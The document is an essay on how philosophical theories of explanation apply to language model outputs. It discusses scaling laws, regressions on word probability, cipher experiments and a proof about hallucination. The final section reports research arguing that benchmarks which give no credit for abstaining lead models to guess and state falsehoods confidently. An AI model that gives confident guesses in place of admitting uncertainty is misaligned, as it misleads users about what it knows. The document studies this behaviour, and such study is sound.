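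Salmon's and Railton's accounts are hard to apply to ordinary sampling software. Salmon requires that no further fact would change the probabilities, and Railton requires that they be real physical chances. But given the state of the random number generator, the answer "Perth" was certain. So Hempel, Salmon and Railton would all have to agree that the complete explanation of this answer includes that state. Their dispute applies more directly to software that takes its random numbers from a physical source such as radioactive decay.

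### Flagpoles and birth control pills

A well-known counterexample suggests that something is missing from Hempel's account even when the laws have no exceptions. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. But one can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length in the same way, and this doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

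Suppose a developer finds that the logits of Canberra and Sydney differed by 1 and that their log-odds were 2. The developer can deduce from the softmax formula that the temperature was 0.5. This deduction meets all of Hempel's conditions, but it doesn't explain the temperature, which was 0.5 because somebody chose that setting.

The other counterexample, due to Salmon, concerns John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes the pills gets pregnant, so we can deduce that Jones won't, but the pills are irrelevant to why he doesn't. Similarly, every network trained to predict the next token outputs tokens from its vocabulary, so we can deduce that a particular trained network will do so. But a network with random weights would also output tokens from its vocabulary, so the training doesn't explain the result.

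According to James Woodward (1997), a generalisation explains an outcome if it describes how the outcome would differ if someone intervened to change things, and if it stays true under at least some such interventions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives a related definition of a cause for use with language models. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else stays fixed.

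This handles both counterexamples. Moving a lamp can change the length of the shadow without changing the pole, and Jones still wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills. Similarly, changing the temperature setting alters the probabilities, but editing them in a log doesn't alter the setting.

Woodward's account also doesn't require laws without exceptions. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of two versions of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell. Biologists use this law to explain inheritance, although some genes are exceptions. Regularities that researchers have measured in language models might likewise explain outputs, despite their exceptions.

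Interventions also distinguish causes from factors that occur alongside them. Most users of the operator's product might be pharmacists who write in clinical language, and the model might be responding to their wording instead of the system prompt. The refusal rates would look the same in either case. To find out, one could add the system prompt to other people's questions without changing their wording. If the refusal rate doesn't change, B belongs in Salmon's list only because it is correlated with another factor.

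Hitchcock and Woodward argue that one explanation is deeper than another if its generalisation holds under a wider range of changes. The rule linking log-odds to logits and temperature holds for any prompt and any model that samples this way. The 95 per cent refusal rate can stop holding as soon as people send different prompts. A generalisation about how the model responds to clinical instructions would probably fall between the two.

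### Whether listing the weights explains an output

A few philosophers have applied these accounts to neural networks. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, discuss an 18-layer network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms by density. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and its classifications agreed with expert assessments 77 per cent of the time in testing and 90 per cent in a clinic.

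Erasmus and colleagues argue that any single classification can be given a deductive-nomological explanation. The explanation lists the weights, the connections between the network's units and the numbers that encode the image, and adds the rule that the network assigns the image to the most probable class. They explain why the network is usually accurate separately, using the inductive-statistical model and facts about the network's training procedure and data.

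Their premises include the network's output value, which makes the argument circular. An explanation would have to derive this value from the weights and the image. They also describe inductive-statistical explanation more loosely than Hempel does. In one of their examples, a BRCA1 mutation explains a patient's breast cancer by making it more probable, whereas Hempel would require the mutation to make it highly probable.

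Their main claim is that a more complex explanation is still an explanation. A deduction with millions of premises can be as valid as one with three, even if nobody can follow it. On this view, people lack an understanding of large networks rather than an explanation. Millière and Buckner disagree, at least about language models. They think a complete mathematical description of a model would be useless on its own for explaining its behaviour in specific contexts. They want an account of which internal parts do what.

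Yunus Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), replies to Erasmus and colleagues that complexity can matter to explanation itself. He uses Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, on which we explain by deriving many different phenomena from a few reused patterns of argument. Newton's laws let us do this for planets, tides and projectiles. The mammogram network performs only one task, and deriving its outputs requires an enormous number of weights as premises, so Prasetya concludes that it can't be explained in this sense.

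His first reason is weaker for a general-purpose language model, which translates, writes code and answers questions about geography with the same weights. His second is stronger, since many language models have billions of weights. Prasetya allows that this second objection could be met by finding a smaller set of principles from which the weights follow. The training procedure fits in a fairly short program, but deriving the weights from it also requires all the training data. A law that predicted the outputs without requiring that data would unify far more.

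Whether a list of weights explains "Sydney" seems to depend on what one wants to know. Given the weights and the noise, one can show that the output had to be "Sydney", which is all that Hempel asks for. Someone with the weights can also rerun the model to find out what it would have answered to any other prompt, which is the kind of information Woodward cares about. But the list doesn't reveal what the answer depended on until someone tries other prompts or changes something inside the network.

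### "It was trained to predict the next token"

As a covering-law explanation of "Sydney", this familiar sentence needs at least two more premises:

1. Law: networks trained to predict the next token tend to output likely continuations of the text they receive.
2. Condition: developers trained this network to predict the next token.
3. Condition: "Sydney" is a likely continuation of "The capital of Australia is".
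4. Therefore, the network output "Sydney".

Line 1 is too vague to derive much from. "Likely" could mean common in the training data, but later training with other objectives can move a model away from that data. If "likely" means likely according to the model, line 1 is close to a description of sampling and would also hold for a network with random weights.

Line 2 leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it would be just as true if the answer had been "Canberra".

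The explanation depends mostly on line 3, which the original sentence doesn't mention. If our only evidence for line 3 is that the model answered "Sydney", we have learned nothing new about why it did. We could get independent evidence by counting how often "Sydney" follows similar phrases in the training text. But then the content of the text favours "Sydney", and the same objective with different text might have favoured "Canberra".

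Even if we grant all three premises, they don't imply line 4, so this isn't a deductive-nomological explanation. It also fails as an inductive-statistical explanation, because "Sydney" had a probability of only 0.259 and because the class of all networks trained on next-token prediction leaves out nearly everything we know about this network and this prompt. Railton's account would require a law that gives the probability 0.259, and line 1 gives no probability.

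On Salmon's account, whether the training helps explain "Sydney" depends on the comparison class. Among language models, nearly all of which learned by next-token prediction, the training makes no difference to the probability of "Sydney". It makes a large difference if the class includes networks with random weights, because an untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens might give "Sydney" a probability of around one in 100,000.

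On Woodward's account, too, the sentence explains something. Without training, the network would have produced a meaningless string, so the training explains why the answer was an Australian city rather than a random token. But the sentence doesn't identify any change that would have turned "Sydney" into "Canberra". Removing documents that get the capital wrong might have done it, as might mentioning Parliament House in the prompt, and neither would have changed the training objective.

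Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating "it does next-token prediction" as an account of how a model works. Their criticism applies most clearly to statements about what the model is doing now. "It was trained to predict the next token" is a claim about the model's history, so it at least identifies a cause.

Someone could defend the sentence as shorthand. The philosopher Michael Scriven explained a spilled inkwell by saying that his knee hit the desk. Hempel replied that this explanation tacitly relies on a law connecting such knocks with such spills. A person who mentions next-token prediction might similarly be relying on a regularity that connects how often a phrase appears in the training text with the probability of an answer. Stating that regularity would improve line 1, but it needs its own evidence, and to apply it to "Sydney" we would still have to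 check what the training text contained.

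## Measured regularities in language model behaviour

Researchers have measured regularities in language models that are much more exact than "networks trained to predict the next token tend to output likely continuations". Some predict the average loss over millions of tokens, or a score on a test. Others predict the probability of a word in a sentence, or the token that a model ranks first. In small artificial experiments, one predicts the probability of every possible next token after a particular sequence. Explaining why a model answered "Sydney" requires a regularity that applies to a single prompt, and the most widely used ones don't.

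### Scaling laws

Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know in advance how low its loss will go. Researchers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to smaller or shorter training runs and extend it to bigger ones. For the amount of training, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, write it as a power law:

$$L(N) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

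Here $N$ is the amount of training, $L(\infty)$ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants researchers estimate from measured runs. Formulas that also account for model size add a similar term for the number of weights.

Suppose a model's loss is 2.6 after a billion tokens, 2.2 after 10 billion and 2.0 after 100 billion. Each tenfold increase in tokens halves the gap between the loss and a floor of 1.8, so $\alpha$ is about 0.3. The formula then predicts a loss of 1.9 after a trillion tokens.

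Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that developers can predict final pretraining loss with reasonable accuracy from model size and computing budget. They don't think a good fit amounts to understanding, since someone could fit a curve to past runs without knowing what causes the pattern. By Woodward's standard, though, a scaling law partly explains the average loss, because it describes how the loss would differ if developers doubled the training data.

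Even a very accurate prediction of a model's average loss barely constrains its answer to a single prompt. Suppose developers measure the loss on 10 million tokens of text, one of which is the last word of "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If the model's probability for that word fell from 0.705 to 0.01, the loss on it would rise from 0.35 to 4.61, but the average would rise by only 0.0000004. Even if one token in 100,000 were the name of a capital and the loss rose by the same amount on all of them, the average would rise by only about 0.00004. Both increases are too small to detect with a forecast that is accurate to 0.01.

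With an average loss of 1.9, at most 41 per cent of tokens can have a loss above 4.61 (a probability below 0.01), because no token can have a negative loss. But the average doesn't determine which tokens those are. Trott points out that it combines many different things that a model may learn at different times. Biderman and colleagues cite recent work in which particular skills improved suddenly while the average changed smoothly.

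### From loss to test scores

Some researchers have tried to predict performance on particular tasks. Biderman and colleagues report that they successfully extended predictions to some benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss because a benchmark usually counts correct answers. Suppose a test takes the model's most probable option as its answer. On one question, the correct option's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40 while a wrong option's falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The loss on the correct option drops from 1.61 to 0.92, but the model still gets the question wrong. If the two probabilities then swap, the loss falls only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.80, but the model now gets the question right. A forecaster therefore needs a second relationship, between loss and score, which may not hold for every test.

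Even a perfect prediction that a model will get 80 per cent of a test right doesn't show which questions it will get wrong. As with the 95 per cent refusal rate, the figure for a narrower class of questions, such as those about capitals, may be very different.

Biderman and colleagues want to extend the same approach to other properties, including social bias and memorisation, a model's tendency to reproduce its training text. They describe a 2023 finding that checkpoints from partway through a training run predict the finished model's memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models do. Information about the particular run therefore helps in predicting memorisation, alongside the general effect of size.

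### Word frequency, word sequences and similarity

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined the probabilities of individual words across 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Most of the models were transformers, but the team also trained some with two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV.

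The team took English sentences that didn't appear in the models' training data and picked one word from each, always the fifth or later. The main analysis and a check on held-out data together covered about 117,000 words. At each checkpoint, the team recorded the log probability the model gave the chosen word, then tried to predict it from three other numbers.

One predictor is the word's overall frequency in a large body of text. Another is its 5-gram probability, which is how often it follows the four words before it. If "capital of Australia is" occurred 400 times and "Canberra" came next in 300 of them, the 5-gram probability of "Canberra" would be 0.75. When a five-word sequence (a 5-gram) never occurs, the team drops the earliest word, counts again and multiplies the result by 0.4. The remaining predictor is how similar the word's meaning is to that of the words before it. The team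 measures this with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that separate software assigns to words so that related words have similar lists.

A linear regression combines the three:

$$\log p_{\text{model}} = b_0 + b_1 \log p_{\text{frequency}} + b_2 \log p_{\text{5-gram}} + b_3\, s + \text{error}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity, and the team estimates the $b$ coefficients separately for each checkpoint. The fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variance in $\log p_{\text{model}}$ that the predictors account for. The variance is across words at a single checkpoint, for instance between the common word "the" in one sentence and the rare word "zoologist" in another.

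The fit peaked early in training, when the models' probabilities followed word frequency most closely, at between 86 and 98 per cent depending on the model. The 98 per cent figure therefore describes a model that had learned mainly which words are common. The fit then fell sharply, most of all in the largest models, but after the first 32 to 128 updates it stayed at or above 50 per cent.

Michaelov and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variance in large models reflects more complex cues, because these models' benchmark scores improve while the fit falls. Their predictors leave out sequences longer than five words. They also give a word the same vector in every sentence, so they do not capture how context changes its meaning.

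Explaining 50 per cent of the variance still leaves large errors in individual predictions. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 across words, an $R^2$ of 0.5 leaves errors with a standard deviation of 2.1, so a typical predicted probability is wrong by a factor of about eight. With an $R^2$ of 0.98, the factor is still about 1.5.

The study also never compares two candidates for the same position in a sentence, which is what we need in order to explain why a model answered "Sydney" rather than "Canberra". One could apply the regression to both words and subtract. Suppose "Canberra" follows the phrase four times as often as "Sydney", "Sydney" is five times as common overall, and both are equally similar to the context. With invented coefficients of 0.5 for the 5-gram and 0.3 for frequency, the log-odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" are

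$$0.5 \log 4 - 0.3 \log 5 = 0.21$$

The odds are then only 1.2 to 1, although the phrase itself favours "Canberra" by 4 to 1. Michaelov and colleagues found that models give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts alone would justify. This could explain "Sydney", but errors of a factor of eight on each word could easily reverse the result.

The team also repeated the analysis with counts from text the model hadn't trained on, and the fit hardly changed. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model's own training documents produced a particular probability, since the counts may mostly reflect how people write English.

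Michaelov and colleagues found the same pattern across different architectures, sizes and training data, and suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive factor. But every model in the study was trained on this task, and mainly on English text. Separating the effect of the objective from that of the text would require training models on the same text with a different objective.

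### Choosing a rule after the fact

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) uses similar counts but allows a different rule for each prediction. A rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, deletes it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. For the context "the tired dog", one rule keeps every token and counts what follows "the tired dog" in the training text. Another deletes "tired" and counts what follows "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard and counts what follows "the", any token, and then "dog". There are 378 distinct rules.

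Nguyen trained a model with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia. For each token in new text from the same source, he found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. That rule and the model ranked the same token first in 79 per cent of cases on TinyStories and 68 per cent on Wikipedia.

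In one story, the model's top prediction after "Roxy loved to" was "play". The closest rule, which matched a full stop, any token, and then "loved to", also predicted "play", though the story continued with "climb". Later in the story, the model predicted "would" after "She", but even the closest rule predicted a different token.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Nguyen picks each rule after seeing the model's prediction. Suppose the rule that uses all of "The capital of Australia is" favours "Canberra", and a rule that keeps only "Australia is" favours "Sydney". One of the two rules will match whichever answer the model ranks higher, much as Hempel's ambiguous statistical explanations could account for either outcome. If there were a rule for each token in the vocabulary that always predicted that token, one of them would match the model's first choice every time.

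Nguyen recognises this problem and also measures the distance between the rules' probabilities and the model's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On TinyStories, the average distance is 0.27 for the best of the 378 rules, compared with 0.47 for a single fixed rule that uses the longest recent sequence found in the training text. Rules that always predict one token would score badly whenever the model split its probability between several tokens, so the n-gram rules capture some real structure in the model's predictions.

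The fixed rule better shows how much one could predict without seeing the model's output. It matches the model's first choice for 57 per cent of tokens on TinyStories and 44 per cent on Wikipedia. Allowing more kinds of rule, and choosing between them after seeing the model's output, raises the match by more than 20 percentage points.

Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because an explanation would have to predict when and why each rule applies. He found a partial clue to when a rule applies by training five models on the same stories in different orders. When the five models made very similar predictions about what came next, some n-gram rule usually came close to those predictions, even if the context was rare in the training text. This similarity can be used to predict where some rule will work, but not which one. Measuring it also requires several training runs,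 which would be very expensive for a large model.

### Memorising or generalising

Wurgaft and colleagues specify in advance how a model's predictions should depend on its training. They study in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its prompt to make better predictions without changing its weights.

In one of three artificial tasks, each "urn" holds balls of several types in fixed proportions. For every training sequence, the software picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, and a small transformer learns to predict the next ball. The number of urns, $D$, ranges from 4 to 4,096. The other two tasks involve learning a linear relationship between numbers and labelling items using examples in the prompt.

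The team compares the transformer with two ideal predictors. A memorising predictor treats the sequence as coming from one of the urns used in training and calculates which is likely. A generalising predictor treats any proportions as possible and estimates the urn's proportions from the balls drawn so far.

Suppose one urn holds 90 per cent red balls and another holds 20 per cent, with the rest blue. The prompt is red, red, blue. The probability of this sequence is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 from the first urn and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 from the second. The first urn is therefore the source with probability 0.72, and the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.70 for the next draw. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour, which gives red 3 out of 5, or 0.60.

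Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer's prediction as a weighted average of these two. The log-odds of the weight on memorising are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $\Delta L(D)$ is how much memorising lowers the average loss on training sequences. The team estimates the complexities of the two predictors, $K_M$ and $K_G$, by compressing the code for each one along with any data it needs. The memorising predictor needs a table of all the urns, so it becomes more complex as $D$ grows.

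The factor $N^{1-\alpha}$ comes from the power law for loss. An ideal learner would gain evidence in proportion to the amount of training, but in this formula evidence grows more slowly than training. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, four times as much training would provide only twice as much evidence. In the urn example, an $\eta$ of 1 gives memorising a weight of 0.73, so the predicted probability of red is 0.67.

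According to the formula, simplicity matters most early in training and favours the generalising predictor. With more training, the lower loss from memorising can outweigh its extra complexity. The switch to memorising should happen later with more urns, and the delay should grow faster than the number of urns. The transformers followed this pattern, although in the last two cases they moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicted.

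The formula has three adjustable constants, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The team fitted them to the transformer's outputs under 80 per cent of the combinations of training length and number of tasks, and held back the rest for testing. Fitting requires outputs from models that have already been trained, but not access to their weights. Averaged over many versions of each task, $R^2$ was 0.97 for the linear task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97 for the urn task, and agreement was 0.92 for the labelling task.

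These results depend on features of toy tasks that ordinary language lacks. The researchers created the urns, so they could write down both ideal predictors exactly. Nobody can do this for all the documents relevant to the capital of Australia. The formula also assumes that only two strategies matter, which wasn't true at the very start of training. It further assumes a particular way that complexity affects what a transformer learns, which Wurgaft and colleagues regard as a crucial limitation. The team tested the formula's predictions only on sequences from tasks the transformers had trained on.

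Within the toy tasks, though, the formula does what Railton requires of a law. Given the training conditions and a particular sequence of balls, one can use it to derive the probability that the model's next ball is red, and how that probability would change with more urns or more training.

### Comparing the four

The table compares how widely researchers have tested each regularity with what it can predict about a single output.

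| Regularity | Where researchers have tested it | Prediction for one output |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Pretraining runs over a wide range of sizes | Almost none |
| Three predictors of word probability (Michaelov and colleagues) | Models with up to 12 billion weights and three architectures, on English text | A rough probability for a given word |
| N-gram rules (Nguyen) | Models with up to 1.4 billion weights, on children's stories and Wikipedia | With one fixed rule, the model's first choice about half the time |
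| Memorising against generalising (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Small transformers on three artificial tasks | A close estimate of the model's prediction |

The regularities with the widest and narrowest scope are, respectively, the least and most precise about a single output. But narrower scope doesn't always bring more precision. Nguyen's rules apply to fewer models than the regression does, and the right rule still can't be identified in advance.

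The explanation "it was trained to predict the next token" lacks a law, and in the "Sydney" example, the regression by Michaelov and colleagues comes closest to supplying one. It relates counts from text to the probability of a word, and anyone can check the counts without querying the model. Michaelov and colleagues did not test how well the regression predicts the log-odds of two rival answers to the same prompt, or whether it still holds after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. We would need to know both to use it as an explanation.

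## Explaining outputs by the task the model was trained on

Michaelov and colleagues got their regression by fitting a formula to measurements. Another approach is to work out from the training task what a system would have to do to predict Internet text well, then check whether language models behave that way. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) call this the teleological approach, meaning that it explains a system's behaviour by the problem that shaped it. For language models, that problem is mainly autoregression, or predicting each word from the words before it.

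McCoy and colleagues compare language models' mistakes to human back pain. People may get back pain so often partly because they walk on two legs with a body plan that mammals evolved for walking on four. A network trained to predict text might likewise make characteristic mistakes when asked to decode a cipher or reverse a list.

### From next-word prediction to wrong answers

A system that predicts text well has to give high probabilities to likely continuations. McCoy and colleagues break these probabilities down with Bayes' rule:

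$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

$P(\text{output})$ is how probable the output is as a piece of text, whatever the input. $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$, the likelihood, is how probable the input would be if that output were the right one. When a task has only one right answer, the likelihood of every wrong answer is zero, so it shouldn't matter whether the right answer is an ordinary sentence or a bizarre one. But a network that learned from examples probably won't estimate the likelihood perfectly. If it gives some wrong answers a likelihood above zero, it can output one of them because it is a more ordinary sentence than the right answer.

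The team derives three predictions. Models should be more accurate when the correct output is probable text. They should also do better on tasks that are common in Internet text, because more examples should improve estimates of the likelihood. And they should sometimes do better when the input is probable, but mainly on tasks where that particular input needs to have appeared in training.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that the estimates are imperfect. Bayes' rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities, including those of a model that decodes every cipher correctly, so it can't by itself imply that probable answers are easier. The derivation also isn't specific to next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any statistical learner to be better at common tasks.

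### Eleven tasks and five models

The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3 and Claude 3 on 11 tasks, most of which a short program could solve. The tasks included reversing and sorting lists of words, counting the words in a list, forming acronyms, multiplying numbers and using simple ciphers. Most conditions had 100 test items. The temperature was 0 (greedy decoding), so random sampling should have played little part in the errors.

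To vary the probability of the correct output, the team started with sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used another model to replace some words with less likely ones, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words to make the least probable set, which included "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

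The main cipher was rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. People use it online to hide spoilers. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| What the team varied | Task | Accuracy, probable or common | Accuracy, improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Correct output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Correct output | Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
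| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

The most common cipher shifts in a large collection of web text were 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of these shifts, but fewer than 3 per cent for any other shift. A person can undo a shift of 12 or 13 by the same method of counting letters, but 13 is over 100 times more common online. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it may have learned a more general method, though its accuracy was still highest for 13.

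All five models were likewise better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Several of them could convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means computing $\tfrac{9}{5}x + 32$, but did poorly on $\tfrac{7}{5}x + 31$. In the counting task, accuracy often rose at multiples of ten, which are common numbers in text. Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception was giving a public figure's birthday, which can't be worked out from the name.

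McCoy and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Models read tokens instead of letters, which might make ciphers unfairly hard, but all five did well on a spelling test. The statistical analysis also controlled for input and output length.

By Woodward's standard, these experiments show that accuracy depends on how probable the right answer is, because accuracy changed when the team changed the answer. They are weaker evidence that next-word prediction is the cause, because all five models were trained on it, so the team couldn't compare them with models trained differently. The team also chose tasks they expected models to struggle with, so the figures don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

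### One word decoded by hand

In a further test, the team took probable sentences and changed one word in each, so that the sentence was still grammatical but now improbable. They then encoded the results in rot-13. One correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." In rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq". To decode it, we move each letter back 13 places, continuing from Z when we pass A:

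| Cipher letter | p | u | n | a | g | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded letter | c | h | a | n | t | e | d |

"Changed" would have become "punatrq", which differs by one letter. A model whose estimates are slightly loose will therefore give "changed" some likelihood. Suppose it treats this ciphertext as 18 times more likely to come from "chanted" than from "changed". Suppose also that sentences about changing names for security reasons are 200 times more probable than sentences about chanting them. Both numbers are invented. The log-odds of "changed" against "chanted" are then

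$$\log 200 - \log 18 = 5.30 - 2.89 = 2.41$$

The odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of the wrong word, so at temperature 0 the model outputs "changed". To get the right answer, it would need a likelihood ratio above 200.

GPT-4 did answer "changed". On this set of sentences, it and GPT-3.5 gave the more probable sentence more often than the correct one.

Here the teleological approach comes close to explaining a single output. Before seeing GPT-4's answer, someone could have predicted that any mistake in "chanted" would be "changed" rather than "charted" or "chanced", which are also one letter away, but not whether GPT-4 would make a mistake at all. Predicting that would have required knowing how precise its likelihood estimates were, and the argument implies only that they are imperfect.

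The argument also does not establish how the mistake happened. The fifth letter of the ciphertext is "g", so a model could also have produced "changed" by copying this letter without shifting it. Copying any of the other six letters would have produced a non-word such as "phanted". Even if GPT-4 did copy the letter, its tendency to produce probable text might explain why it copied that letter rather than another.

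With a rare shift, the likelihood estimates should be so poor that the output depends mostly on what is common in text. One message with a shift of 10 described a doctor of humanities who had founded a university and a newspaper. GPT-4 decoded it as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. McCoy and colleagues can explain why the wrong answer was a famous passage, but not why it was that one. The ciphertext must still have had some influence, because otherwise a model at temperature 0 would give the same answer to every message, but the team found a variety of sayings and quotations.

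### Reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On shift ciphers, its accuracy was 92 per cent for the most probable sentences and 47 per cent for the least probable. It did much better than GPT-4 on both, but its gap between the most and least probable sentences was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

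Task frequency affected o1 less than it had affected earlier models. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the first letters of words, and also from the second letters, which is a rare task. But on harder versions of some tasks, o1 again did better on the common variant. When every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also used more reasoning tokens when the correct answer was improbable, even on tasks where its accuracy was high.

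McCoy and colleagues take this as support for the teleological approach. They attribute the improvement to the reasoning training and the remaining gap to next-word prediction, although OpenAI hadn't published the details of how it trained o1. However, McCoy and colleagues had given reasons in advance to expect the effects either to fade or to persist, so either result would have fitted the approach. The follow-up does count against the simpler idea that training a model to reason removes its sensitivity to probability.

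*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, decoded a Caesar cipher correctly but often questioned the answer in its reasoning because the output "does not make sense in English". This fits the o1 paper's suggestion that reasoning models may favour lines of thought that end in plausible text.

Newer models may well get every sentence in the original tests right, especially if they can run code. That wouldn't refute McCoy and colleagues, who claim only that some examples are harder than others for language models. But evidence for the claim would then have to come from harder tests, or from the length of the models' reasoning.

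### A proof about birthdays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a different kind of error from the pretraining objective, the hallucination, which is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

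Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model, meaning one that has only been through pretraining, would produce errors even if its training text contained none. False statements in the training text, which people often blame for such answers, are therefore not the only cause. The proof relates generating text to a kind of quiz.

Divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal{E}$. Half the items in the quiz come from the training distribution, so they are all valid. The other half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$. For each item, the quiz asks whether it is valid. Any language model can take this quiz if we count its answer as "valid" whenever it gives the item a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let $\text{err}$ be the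 probability that the model produces an error when it writes. Then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

$\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total probability those texts have in the training distribution.

The proof starts from the fact that twice the quiz error equals the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of valid items that it rejects. The model accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the share of errors it accepts can't exceed the total probability it gives them. The share of valid items it rejects is at most $\delta$ more than the probability it gives to everything at or below that threshold. That probability is the probability of the remaining errors plus at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$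 for valid texts. Adding these bounds shows that twice the quiz error is at most the model's total error rate plus $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ and $\delta$.

The training objective matters because minimising the pretraining loss should make $\delta$ small, which is a weak form of calibration. If a model gives its favoured texts too much or too little probability overall, rescaling that probability would lower the loss.

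If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that, the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the quiz wrong. Kalai and colleagues count both the right date and "I don't know" as valid replies, and $\delta$ is 0 here, so the lower bound on the error rate is $1 - 2/364$, or about 0.995. The true error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

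A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training distribution always gives a date, this model predicts the text poorly, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound drops below zero.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. Suppose a text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. About 20 per cent of further statements from the same source should then concern people whose birthdays weren't in the text. The share of statements whose fact appears only once, here 0.2, is the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$.

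The theorem applies to facts that follow no pattern, so that one person's birthday is no guide to another's. With $N$ training statements and at least $m$ possible wrong answers to each question, the following holds with probability at least 99 per cent:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

As an example, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. But corrections can lower this bound substantially. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is only 7.7 per cent with a million statements and 18 per cent with 100 million.

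The team also proves that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate barely above the singleton rate when $N$ is large, so the bound can't be much higher. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination varied with the novelty of the training set, as an earlier version of the theory predicted.

The theorem is about a rate, but it can help explain a single answer if we add two premises: Kalai's birthday was missing from the training text, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a date anyway. A date chosen with no information is wrong with probability 364/365, which meets Hempel's requirement of high probability. We can then explain why the answer was wrong, but not why the model gave 3 July rather than 15 June, or why it gave a date instead of answering "I don't know".

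### Why models guess

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues accept that later stages of training often reduce hallucination. They argue that hallucination persists because of how developers test models. On a benchmark that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, randomly guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

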